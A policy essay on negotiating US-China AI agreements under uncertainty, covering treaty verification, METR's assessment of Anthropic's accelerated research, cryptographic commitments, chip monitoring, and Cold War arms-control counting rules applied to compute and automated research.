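An old idea in political economy, which Brennan and Buchanan called the veil of uncertainty, is that people agree on fair rules more easily when they don't know whom the rules will favor. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, tested it in a model of treaties to cut pollution. Each country decides whether to join and then how much to cut. With four or more countries, three form a lasting treaty if nobody knows in advance which countries will benefit most. If they do know, only the two that benefit most form one.

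The advantage of ignorance depends on what is unknown. When all countries benefit equally and only the size of the benefit is uncertain, better information leaves treaty members better off and never makes the treaty smaller. Payments between countries also weaken the advantage of ignorance, because those that gain most can compensate the others. With such payments and ten or more countries, full knowledge produces a better total outcome than ignorance. The model describes many countries tempted to let others do the work, which is a different problem from bargaining between two rivals. But it suggests that early bargaining matters most to Washington and Beijing if they cannot compensate each other, for instance in chips.

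*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, applies the idea to the United States and China. In its scenario, one of them will win a decisive lead in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost anything people can. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner would control 10,000 and the loser 1, while an agreement would give each 5,000. The essay assumes that governments care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the agreement offers.

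An even split is acceptable to both sides if the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. On the same assumptions, a United States with an 80 percent chance would value the race at about 1,600 units, far less than the 5,000 it would get from an even split. At 95 percent, it would value the race at about 6,300 and want a larger share. The result depends heavily on the assumption about orders of magnitude, because a government that wanted as many units as possible would value an 80 percent chance at 8,000 and refuse the even split.

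Both governments know that the United States is ahead, but not how the order will change as AI takes over more research. Automation might compound the American lead, or the results might spread to China through copying and hired staff as fast as they appear. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warns that the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI progress begins to feed on itself, may be the last time such things are unknown. Later agreements would reflect bargaining power. The test-ban talks took six years. At today's rate, METR's time horizon would double twenty times in that span, so a negotiation at Cold War pace would probably miss the period of uncertainty altogether.

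An early agreement also has to hold once the uncertainty ends. Forethought accepts that a country confident of taking nearly everything would have a strong reason to defect, and that sanctions and a damaged reputation would not deter it. It suggests that the two countries grow in step and punish small breaches early, or limit the agreement to certain resources or a fixed period. Fearon gives two explanations for war, secrets and promises that states can't be trusted to keep. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that the second matters more as one state approaches AI far beyond human ability. If so, neither side could secure a deal by revealing everything it knew.

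### Whether fear of losing control changes the bargain

In the examples so far, a freeze has mainly been something the leader gets by compensating the follower. If both governments believe that automated research could produce systems nobody controls, a freeze is worth more to both. Both then lose more each year without a deal, which shortens the expected wait in Fearon's model. The leader also becomes willing to offer more. In the offer example, once a freeze is worth more than 12 to the leader, a 40 percent chance that the follower is close is enough to make 6 the better offer. If the follower also fears losing control, it needs less compensation, and the leader may get a freeze with a small offer.

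Fear is also private information, and a frightened government has reason to hide it. American officials can't easily hide their industry's fear, since more than a thousand employees of the leading companies have publicly asked for the means to slow down. Chinese negotiators may take this as evidence that the United States will make concessions to get a freeze, and so demand more in return for one. Or they may take it as evidence that American companies know something alarming, and so demand less.

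Fear may lower the limit two governments agree on without removing the incentive to cheat, although some people argue that governments which were truly afraid would not want to cheat. Suppose that going one step past the limit gives the cheater an advantage worth 3 and adds a danger that each country counts as a loss of 2. The cheater gains 1 and its rival loses 5. If both become more afraid and count the same danger as a loss of 4, cheating at that limit leaves the cheater worse off. But two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, where the next step was less dangerous. If each country counts the danger of that step as a loss of 2, the cheater gains 1 again, because the advantage over a rival that keeps its word is still 3.

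The reply assumes that danger rises gradually. If it rises suddenly, at a point both sides can roughly locate, even a small breach of the limit might harm the cheater more than any advantage could make up for, and fear alone would hold the agreement together. Researchers disagree about whether the rise would be gradual or sudden, and governments can hardly count on its being sudden. They also sometimes keep promises they would gain by breaking. Otherwise, the gain from cheating depends on how long it stays hidden, and at today's pace of AI progress a few months would be enough to matter.

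## Decide what to reveal about your own progress

How long a breach stays hidden depends on how much each side lets the other see. A state that opens its laboratories makes its promises easier to believe, but its rival may learn the methods that put it ahead. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this dilemma is the main reason states have so seldom agreed to limit their weapons.

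### How much inspection a deal needs, and how much it can stand

In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. A cheater who succeeds gains *G*, and trying costs *k*. A cheater who succeeds or is caught loses its reward for complying, which can be at most *S*, the total that the deal saves both states. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the cheater stays honest if

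$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \tau \ge \frac{(\lambda G - k)/S - \lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

If *G* is 50, *k* is 1, *S* is 15 and cheating has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, the watcher has to catch at least half of the failed attempts. At 30 percent, it has to catch about 90 percent of them. Automation probably raises this chance, λ, because a laboratory that resumed forbidden research would get results sooner. A trigger for automated research would therefore need closer monitoring as the technology improves. A more valuable deal needs less monitoring. If *S* is 30 and the chance of success is 20 percent, catching one failed attempt in eight is enough.

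Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They also set a maximum, the security requirement. The more the watcher learns, the more it would gain by breaking the deal and using that knowledge to race ahead, and past some point it would prefer to do so. The deal survives only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspectors can't catch half of the breaches without seeing enough to copy their host's methods, no amount of inspection will work.

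If inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would expose a cheater at once, leaving it no better off than without a deal. The practical task is therefore to prove compliance without revealing the other secrets kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare nuclear reactors, which are large, few and often civilian, with the military bases where engineers could turn nuclear material into bombs. Inspecting reactors is much less risky for the host. Automated research resembles the bases, because a log that shows how much of an experiment an AI system designed usually shows the experiment too.

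### What states have refused to show

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that inspections would also have exposed Saddam Hussein's security arrangements. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons programs and also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Koblentz found no evidence for the usual explanation, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A laboratory that turns inspectors away may likewise be protecting a training method or a stock of smuggled chips, so a refusal does not prove that it has crossed a threshold.

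States hide weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspections. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces, which would have required inspections because civilian factories could quickly switch to making military aircraft. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want France to see the "bareness of the cupboard." A state that was behind in AI and had exaggerated its progress would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

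During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites let each side count the other's missiles. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realized it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. In 1987 the two sides settled on a treaty that put a sensor at the exit of a missile plant to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. American officials knew some violations could still go undetected, but they judged that the sensor would catch enough.

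Coe and Vaynman judge the danger of inspection largely by what officials said about it at the time, and officials can exaggerate. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. When AI companies tell their government that something is too sensitive to show, the government should ask whether secrecy protects the country or only the company.

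### What an offer gives away

Bargaining reveals information before anyone has agreed to an inspection. Suppose Chinese analysts know that the best public American model has a time horizon of 27 hours, but not how good the unreleased ones are. They think there is a 20 percent chance that the strongest has a time horizon of 160 hours, and otherwise expect 80 hours or less.

China proposes a threshold of 100 hours, and the American delegation refuses. If American laboratories had already passed 100 hours, the delegation would almost certainly refuse, say nine times in ten. If they had not, it might still refuse for other reasons, say three times in ten. The refusal then raises the analysts' estimate from 20 percent to

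$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 43\ \text{percent}$$

The Americans then propose 320 hours, which is one doubling above a 160-hour model and would leave the laboratories about 3.6 months before the limits began. Suppose a delegation with such a model would choose this number six times in ten, and one with a weaker model twice in ten. After one refusal and one proposed number, the same calculation raises the Chinese side's estimate that the Americans have a secret 160-hour model to 69 percent.

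A draft list of forbidden methods could be even more useful to a rival. A Chinese laboratory with twenty promising training methods and enough chips to test five each quarter would need a year to try them all. If the American draft restricts three of them, the laboratory would know to test those three first.

These inferences weaken if the rival suspects a bluff, and governments have reason to misrepresent their progress. If strong and weak delegations refused equally often, the rival would learn nothing from a refusal. A government can avoid revealing its progress without bluffing by choosing its opening threshold before anyone briefs its negotiators on unreleased models, or by letting outside experts from both countries propose one. Either way, its own companies may have already crossed the proposed threshold. To avoid revealing its research methods, it can propose limits on a result, such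 as the share of experiments that no person approved, instead of naming the technique that produces it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The closest thing so far to an inspection of automated research took place inside Anthropic this year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

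The public evidence for METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed comes mainly from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index of ability. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain in its overall judgment and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life."

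Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. Besides the analysis of bottlenecks, it withheld intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving, and forecasts. Its fear of helping other developers is plausible, because a competitor that knew which bottlenecks mattered would know where to put its staff and chips. METR adds that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed, and a list of forbidden methods has the same problem. A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed a different Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance. This time, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

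Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so she relied partly on colleagues she knew. Mowshowitz also accepted the finding but wanted Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

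A Chinese official has no such reason to trust METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and American officials would not accept a Beijing institute's unsupported word about DeepSeek. Anthropic would also be unlikely to show a Chinese inspector as much as it showed METR, since Chinese companies are among the developers it does not want to accelerate. Rival states therefore have to replace the evidence a laboratory withholds with something both can check.

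Part of METR's arrangement would still suit a treaty. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A treaty could likewise let a laboratory withhold evidence but not block publication of the inspectors' main conclusions. It should not let a laboratory withdraw a check, as Anthropic did midway through the assessment when it dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A limit such as the AI Futures Project's 70–25–5 split would depend on that kind of examination.

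### How to prove a claim without showing the evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) examine how one state could check another's AI work while protecting its secrets. The table combines their findings on monitoring with simpler methods that negotiators could use immediately.

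| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves uncertain | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by a trusted third party | Any claim the assessor has enough access to check | Whether the assessor is impartial and secure | Now |
| Sealed simultaneous submissions | Neither side changed its figure after seeing the other's | Whether either figure is true | Now |
| Cryptographic commitment | A record has not changed since a given date | Whether the record was true and complete | Now for sealing records; pilots for checking them against the chips' work |
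| Yes-or-no result from a jointly checked machine | A particular model passed or failed an agreed test | Whether the laboratory has a stronger model | After several years of serious work |
| Monitoring of chips | What large groups of chips were doing | Small-scale work | Staff interviews now; reliable devices in several years |

A third party fails if it is biased or if one side's spies get inside it, as American spies did in Iraq. METR says attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models this year and later probed its public-facing systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Commercial ties are another risk. One member of METR's Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. An assessor trusted by both Washington and Beijing would need members from both countries and stronger defenses, because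 two intelligence services would have a motive to break in.

Sealed submissions would stop the gradual leak of information in the 100-hour offer example. The Americans write down the lowest threshold they would accept, the Chinese write down the highest, and a mediator announces only whether the two are compatible. If the thresholds are incompatible, neither side learns how far apart they are. Each side still has a motive to misstate its figure, and both must trust the mediator.

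A cryptographic commitment can replace the sealed envelope. The laboratory runs a file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can work back to the file or construct a different one that matches. The laboratory hands over the string in January. If a dispute arises in June, it shows the file to an inspector, who recomputes the string and checks that it matches. If the file contained only the number 160, a rival could discover it by hashing every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and comparing the results with the string. To prevent this, the laboratory adds a long random text before hashing and keeps that text secret until it shows the inspector the file.

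A record can be false before it is sealed. Inspectors could test it by choosing random segments of a training run, repeating them on trusted machines and comparing the results. If a tenth of the segments were false and repetition always exposed them, checking 7 would catch the laboratory about 52 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁷), and checking 20 about 88 percent of the time. Seven checks would just satisfy the first example of Coe and Vaynman's minimum.

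Small pilots of this technique exist. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's system, which repeats computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and uses devices that read the traffic between the chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes the failures. Leading developers use hundreds of thousands of chips, far more than Amodo's single rack.

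Harack and colleagues propose a data center whose hardware both states have checked. A laboratory could load a model there, the machines would run an agreed test, and only the answer would leave the building. The answer should be as narrow as the missile sensor's. But a rival could still combine several yes-or-no answers to learn more. There are eight doublings between 10 and 2,560 hours, so a rival free to choose the threshold each time could find which doubling the model falls in with three questions. The treaty therefore has to fix the thresholds and dates of the tests in advance.

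A single trigger level would hide too much about a laboratory's progress. According to Brinsa, METR thought Anthropic's August report would have been more informative if it had put the speed-up at "roughly two" rather than "less than two." A treaty could add a lower warning level, like the yellow lines in the Shanghai framework, but the rival would then learn when a laboratory passes it.

The machine can test only the model that the laboratory brings to it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors account for all large-scale use of AI chips, so that no large group of chips is left over for a hidden model. They suggest security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. They expect states to find ways around all three until researchers solve many technical problems. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews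 and intelligence work need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

Some of the claims that chip monitoring can prove matter little for a trigger on automated research. Amodo's examples include proof that a group of chips is running finished models and not training new ones, but finished models can do research too. Another of its examples is better suited to a trigger. It is proof that the model doing a company's internal research is a specific one that has passed agreed tests. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so it could miss a small but important experiment.

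Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. A government could also make compliance easier to prove by keeping its military work off the clusters it expects inspectors to monitor.

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-center computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. In the earlier example of a 160-hour trigger, the leader reaches the threshold in about nine months, so a first agreement would have to rely on outside assessors, interviews and sealed records. Laboratories could start sealing their records before any agreement exists, at almost no cost and without showing them to anyone. If they wait until a treaty requires it, they will have no sealed record of what they did in 2026 to compare later work with.

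## Write definitions and counting rules

A sealed record can settle a dispute only if the two governments have agreed on what it should contain. They have to decide which operations count, toward which model, and against which country. American and Soviet negotiators had to make similar decisions about missiles and bombers from 1969 onward. They settled most of their disputes with a counting rule, a convention for what counts toward a limit when nobody can observe the real quantity.

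### The heavy missile that nobody defined

SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles, barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones. The United States wanted this rule because it feared the very large Soviet SS-9. It also wanted a numerical definition of "heavy", so that Moscow could not replace its smaller SS-11 with a much bigger missile. The Soviet delegation replied that the agreement didn't need one.

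The published text of SALT I's *Interim Agreement* (1972) includes a unilateral statement that the American delegation made on 26 May 1972, the last day of the talks. Under this statement, the United States would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. The statement did not bind the Soviet Union, which had rejected it, and did not put a number on "significantly".

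The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a much larger missile than the SS-11 it replaced. Washington complained in 1975, but the State Department conceded in a July 1979 report, printed in a U.S. Senate hearing, that the SS-19's size had not violated the agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the Soviets had left such terms undefined on purpose. Whatever the motive, the lack of definitions favored the side that was preparing to deploy a larger missile.

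SALT II, signed in June 1979, settled the definition of a heavy missile by comparison with existing missiles. Under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Federation of American Scientists, 1979), a missile is heavy if either its launch weight or its throw-weight, roughly the payload it can carry, exceeds that of the heaviest light missile deployed by either side at signature, which was the SS-19. This let the Soviet Union keep the SS-19 while giving the United States a ceiling just above it.

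The two sides handled another vague phrase better in 1972. They agreed not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of missile silos, and the Soviet minister accepted the American ambassador's proposal that this meant at most 10 to 15 percent. But a silo 15 percent wider holds 32 percent more (1.15² = 1.32), and one that is also 15 percent deeper holds 52 percent more (1.15³ = 1.52). SALT II capped the increase in volume at 32 percent. For existing silos, it measured the increase from their size in May 1972, so neither side could enlarge a silo by the permitted amount twice.

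### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

By the mid-1970s one missile could carry several warheads, known as MIRVs, that each hit a different target. A satellite could count silos but could not see how many warheads the missile inside carried. The United States therefore argued for a rule called "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". If a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. SALT II extended the rule to every launcher of a type developed for such missiles.

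In the autumn of 1976 Soviet negotiators accepted most of this but asked for special treatment of two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Iklé told Secretary of State Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that the fields had 180 launchers of the kind built for the SS-19. Some held SS-19s and others SS-11s without MIRVs. American intelligence had no hard evidence on the mix, and the Soviets said most of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs.

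President Jimmy Carter insisted on counting all 180 launchers. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the State Department's record of a late September 1977 meeting, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the question "artificially contrived" because he thought American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart. He accepted the demand anyway and called the decision painful. In return, he relied on Carter's assurance that no separate limit would apply to MIRVs on heavy missiles.

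If the Soviets had described the mix truthfully, the rule counted more than 90 launchers that held no MIRVs as MIRV launchers. That was over a tenth of the 820 land-based MIRV launchers each side could have. The Soviets could accept this for a while because their declaration of June 1979, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, listed 608 such launchers, 212 below the limit.

The rule soon caused trouble for the United States, which had invented it. In November 1978 Soviet negotiators asked how to tell American silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the Minuteman III, which had MIRVs. They said the shelters that the Air Force put over silos during construction made this harder. Washington stopped using the shelters in May 1979.

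A larger problem appeared when President Ronald Reagan proposed to limit warheads instead of launchers. Lowenthal (1982) worked out the effect for Congress in *The START Proposal*. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with three. Its 550 missiles carried 1,650 warheads but would count as 3,850, at seven each, well over the 2,500 that Reagan proposed for all land-based missiles. Each side would also have reason to load every missile fully, since empty places would count as warheads anyway.

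SALT II had recorded an American promise not to deploy the Minuteman III with more than three warheads. Lowenthal doubted that either side would accept such a promise once cuts had made a few hidden warheads more valuable. START I, signed in 1991, was a compromise. In the text published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, each existing type of missile counts as carrying a number of warheads that the two sides agreed on and recorded. A new type counts as carrying the highest number its owner has tested on it. The Minuteman III was counted as carrying three, and inspectors could visit missiles to check.

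SALT II also closed a way around the testing rule. An engineer could make a missile turn and aim as if to release an eleventh warhead, without releasing one, and learn most of what a real test would show. The treaty therefore limited the number of these maneuvers as well as the number of warheads. The United States never ratified SALT II, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, but both countries pledged to respect its limits, and Washington abandoned that commitment in 1986.

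### Five percent of what?

Carter also wanted to stop the testing of all new land-based missiles. Gromyko would accept a ban only on new types with MIRVs. They settled on one new type of light missile for each side, which let both keep a major program but required a definition of "new". Under SALT II, a missile was new if its number of stages or kind of fuel differed from those of every missile tested before May 1979, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent.

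Throw-weight was hard to measure from abroad, so the percentage was less precise than it looked. Analysts calculated throw-weight from the radio signals a missile sent to its own engineers during flight, and the Soviets encrypted some of those signals. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification, which left the two sides to argue about when it did.

The dispute came in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one new type and presented a second missile, the SS-25, as a modernized version of the SS-13 from the 1960s. The Reagan administration calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was more than 5 percent greater than the SS-13's and charged a violation. Moscow disputed the SS-13 figure, which the treaty had not recorded. Both governments could apply the same 5 percent limit and reach opposite answers because they started from different baselines.

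A pause on "new" AI models would need a definition of "new", because developers keep retraining the models they have. A treaty could define a model as new if it scores more than 5 percent above its predecessor on agreed tests. The two governments would have to test the predecessor and write its score into the treaty. Otherwise each small update could become the baseline for the next, and ten updates of 4 percent would raise the score by 48 percent (1.04¹⁰) without producing a "new" model.

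### Bombers at a discount

The Soviet bomber that Americans called Backfire could perhaps reach the United States on some routes. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) recounts that the two sides disagreed fundamentally over whether it was a heavy bomber and should count toward the overall limit. According to another record from the Office of the Historian, Gromyko read an assurance to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance on 22 September 1977. He said the Backfire had a radius of 2,200 kilometers, and that Moscow would not extend this radius to reach the United States, for instance by refueling in the air, or increase the bomber's production rate. SALT II then named the existing heavy bombers and left out the Backfire. The omission favored the Soviet Union and still annoyed American critics years later.

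At the same meeting, Gromyko proposed counting each bomber with long-range cruise missiles as one MIRV launcher. SALT II adopted this rule, although such a bomber could carry up to 20 missiles. The rule gave the Soviets a ceiling on these bombers, in which the Americans led, but the count favored the United States. Carter defended it as compensation for the Soviet advantage in very large missiles.

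START I counted warheads, but it counted fewer for bombers than they could carry. Each American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry 20, and each Soviet one counted as eight, although it could carry 16. These rates applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this type. Bombers with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead each. The discounts favored the United States, which had the stronger bomber force. The usual justification was that bombers take hours to arrive, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

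New START, signed in 2010, counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. Neither the United States nor Russia normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so a count of loaded weapons would have been zero. Sixty bombers able to carry 20 cruise missiles each, or 1,200 in all, would have counted as 600 warheads under START I and as 60 under New START. The rule lasted because both sides understood it. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a serious dispute over how to count bombers.

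### What the missile rules have in common

Negotiators replaced something they couldn't see, such as the warheads in a silo, with something they could, such as the type of launcher or the most warheads ever tested. They accepted an error whose direction and rough size they knew in advance. They also blocked the easiest ways around the rule by counting mock releases or fixing the date from which to measure growth. In the CIA's *SALT II*, a defender of the treaty argued that verification exists to secure the benefits of the other side's compliance, and that a standard requiring every trivial breach to be caught would be too simple.

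Errors in a counting rule put one side at a disadvantage, and each side tried to make it the other. The rule for Derazhnya and Pervomaysk counted against the Soviet Union, the one for the Minuteman III would have counted against the United States, and the bomber discounts helped whichever side had more bombers. Before proposing a counting rule for AI, a delegation should calculate how much the rule would hurt its own laboratories if the treaty later limited something else.

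### A published draft: restricted research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a complete AI treaty. They want governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability because they think it would probably kill everyone. Their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a version led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

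Article VIII of the draft restricts five kinds of research:

- better methods for creating frontier models
- training methods that work across scattered sites or on consumer hardware
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better chip designs

An international agency would classify each activity as "Controlled" or "Banned". States would have to monitor controlled activities and give the agency access to them. The agency could also redefine the categories.

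The article covers research no matter who does it, so inspectors would not have to prove whether a person or an AI system had an idea. This is an advantage over a trigger based on the share of work AI performs. But the article depends on what research "would improve", which researchers often can't know before running the experiment. The missile rules were easier to apply because they depended on tests that had already happened. Drafters could copy them by restricting any experiment that trains a model above a stated size with an undeclared method, whether or not the method works.

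The draft defines the "methods used to create frontier models" but not a frontier model. Its definition also leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompting. A laboratory could therefore improve its automated research by organizing thousands of copies of an existing model into a more effective team without falling under this part of the article, though it could not lawfully use the results to train a better model. This gap may be tolerable in a treaty that halts progress altogether, but it would be the main omission in a trigger for automated research.

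Nor does Article VIII replace research with anything visible from outside. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar methods to enforce it.

### The FLOP thresholds

The draft's limits on training are closer to the missile rules. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Developers must report runs above 10²² FLOP and wait for approval. Several definitions close loopholes in these limits. Developers can store numbers in more or fewer bits, so the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Reinforcement learning counts as training, and so does a large search for good settings if it updates a model's parameters.

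The draft also requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a hidden group this size poses little threat to it. They would reach the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days, which makes that limit much easier to break in secret.

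The lower limit is also weak because it applies to each run, and the draft doesn't state whether compute is totaled across successive runs on the same model. If it isn't, twenty runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be legal but together use 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the limit for a model trained from scratch. SALT II solved the equivalent problem by measuring every silo enlargement from the silo's original size.

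Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴, were already above it. Both countries would therefore stop on the day the treaty took effect, and it would not matter who crossed first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. Negotiators who want a trigger would need a much higher number, but they could keep most of the draft's counting definitions.

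### Four counting rules for automated research

Drafters could extend the method with rules like the following to cover cases that a simple FLOP count or experiment log handles badly.

| Case | Sample rule | Way around it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run split across sites | All computation that shapes one model's weights counts as one run, at any site and on any date | Separate firms train parts of a model and merge them later | Unusually similar weights, shared code, data traffic between sites |
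| Model trained on a rival's outputs | The model carries an agreed share of the rival model's training computation | Buying answers through intermediaries and rewording them | The rival's sales logs, sealed training data, the same rare mistakes in both models |
| Work in foreign data centers | Computation counts against the country whose company chooses the work, and the host country reports it | A front company rents the chips | Payments, customs records, a model too strong for its declared computation |
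| Experiments run by AI agents | Once an agent can start experiments on a cluster, every experiment there counts as AI-run | Agents work through an employee's account | More experiments than the employee could design, staff interviews |

Suppose a compute trigger fires at 10²⁸ FLOP and a company trains one model at four sites, using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at each. Each site stays below the threshold, but the model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁸ exceeds it. If the company cannot produce reliable records, inspectors could assume that all its chips ran at full speed throughout. A million H100s would then reach the threshold in about 117 days. This overcounts training, because chips are idle or serving customers part of the time. The two sides could agree on a discount, as they did for bombers, and count half. If compute grows fourfold a year, halving the count delays the trigger by six months. American companies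 would gain most, because they have more chips and customers.

The rule for copied models would shift the dates by more. In the earlier example the leader's largest run used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the follower's 1 × 10²⁷, both growing fourfold a year. Suppose the follower trains its model on answers from a leader's model that is *a* months old, and the treaty charges it a share *s* of that model's computation. Its count today is

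$$N = x_F + s\,x_L\,g^{-a/12}$$

where *x*<sub>F</sub> and *x*<sub>L</sub> are the two largest runs and *g* is yearly growth. With *a* at four months and the full share charged, *N* is 3.5 × 10²⁷, and the follower reaches 10²⁸ after about 9 months instead of 20. With half the share it takes 13 months. The leader takes 8 months in every case, so charging the full share would almost eliminate the difference between them.

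Beijing would object, and its case would be stronger if the rule applied only to unauthorized copying, since the proof would come mainly from American companies. An even-handed rule would count training on any model's answers, including those from a company's own models. American developers also train new models on the output of older ones, so the leader's date would come earlier too. The rule should cover only answers a developer collected deliberately, not those it picked up by accident from the internet.

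SALT I shows how hard it can be to agree on counting what happens in other countries. Moscow declared that the missile submarines of America's NATO allies should count with America's own toward a limit of 50, and that it could build more if the allies exceeded this. Washington rejected the claim, and the two sides signed with the disagreement on record. An AI treaty that counted only computation on a country's own territory would give both sides a reason to rent chips abroad. MIRI's draft would address this by denying advanced chips to states outside the treaty, but that would take a far larger coalition than two governments. The sample rule needs a default for data centers that will not identify their customers. Inspectors could count such a data center's whole capacity against each treaty state with a known customer there, as the Americans counted every silo in the two disputed fields against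 the Soviets. Companies would then have a strong reason to choose hosts that keep good records.

The rule for AI agents is the closest equivalent of "once MIRVed, all MIRVed", because it counts all the research computation on any cluster where agents can start experiments. Inspectors can't see who thought of an experiment, but they can check a company's access settings to see whether an AI agent is able to start one. Suppose a cluster handles 60 percent of a laboratory's research computation, and experiments designed by AI agents use 30 percent of the laboratory's total. The rule counts 60 percent, so a trigger set at 50 percent would fire early. The laboratory could avoid this by moving human-designed work that uses 20 percent of the total to a cluster that agents can't reach, which would lower the count to 40 percent.

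Lowenthal's objection to the missile rule also applies here. Once a cluster counts in full, the company gains nothing by keeping people in charge of any experiments on it, so the rule could encourage the automation it is supposed to limit. START I dealt with this problem by assigning each missile type a negotiated number of warheads, which inspectors could check. For AI, inspectors could credit each human researcher with a fixed number of experiments and presume that AI ran the rest. They would need to see only the payroll and a count of experiments, which reveal much less than the experiments themselves.

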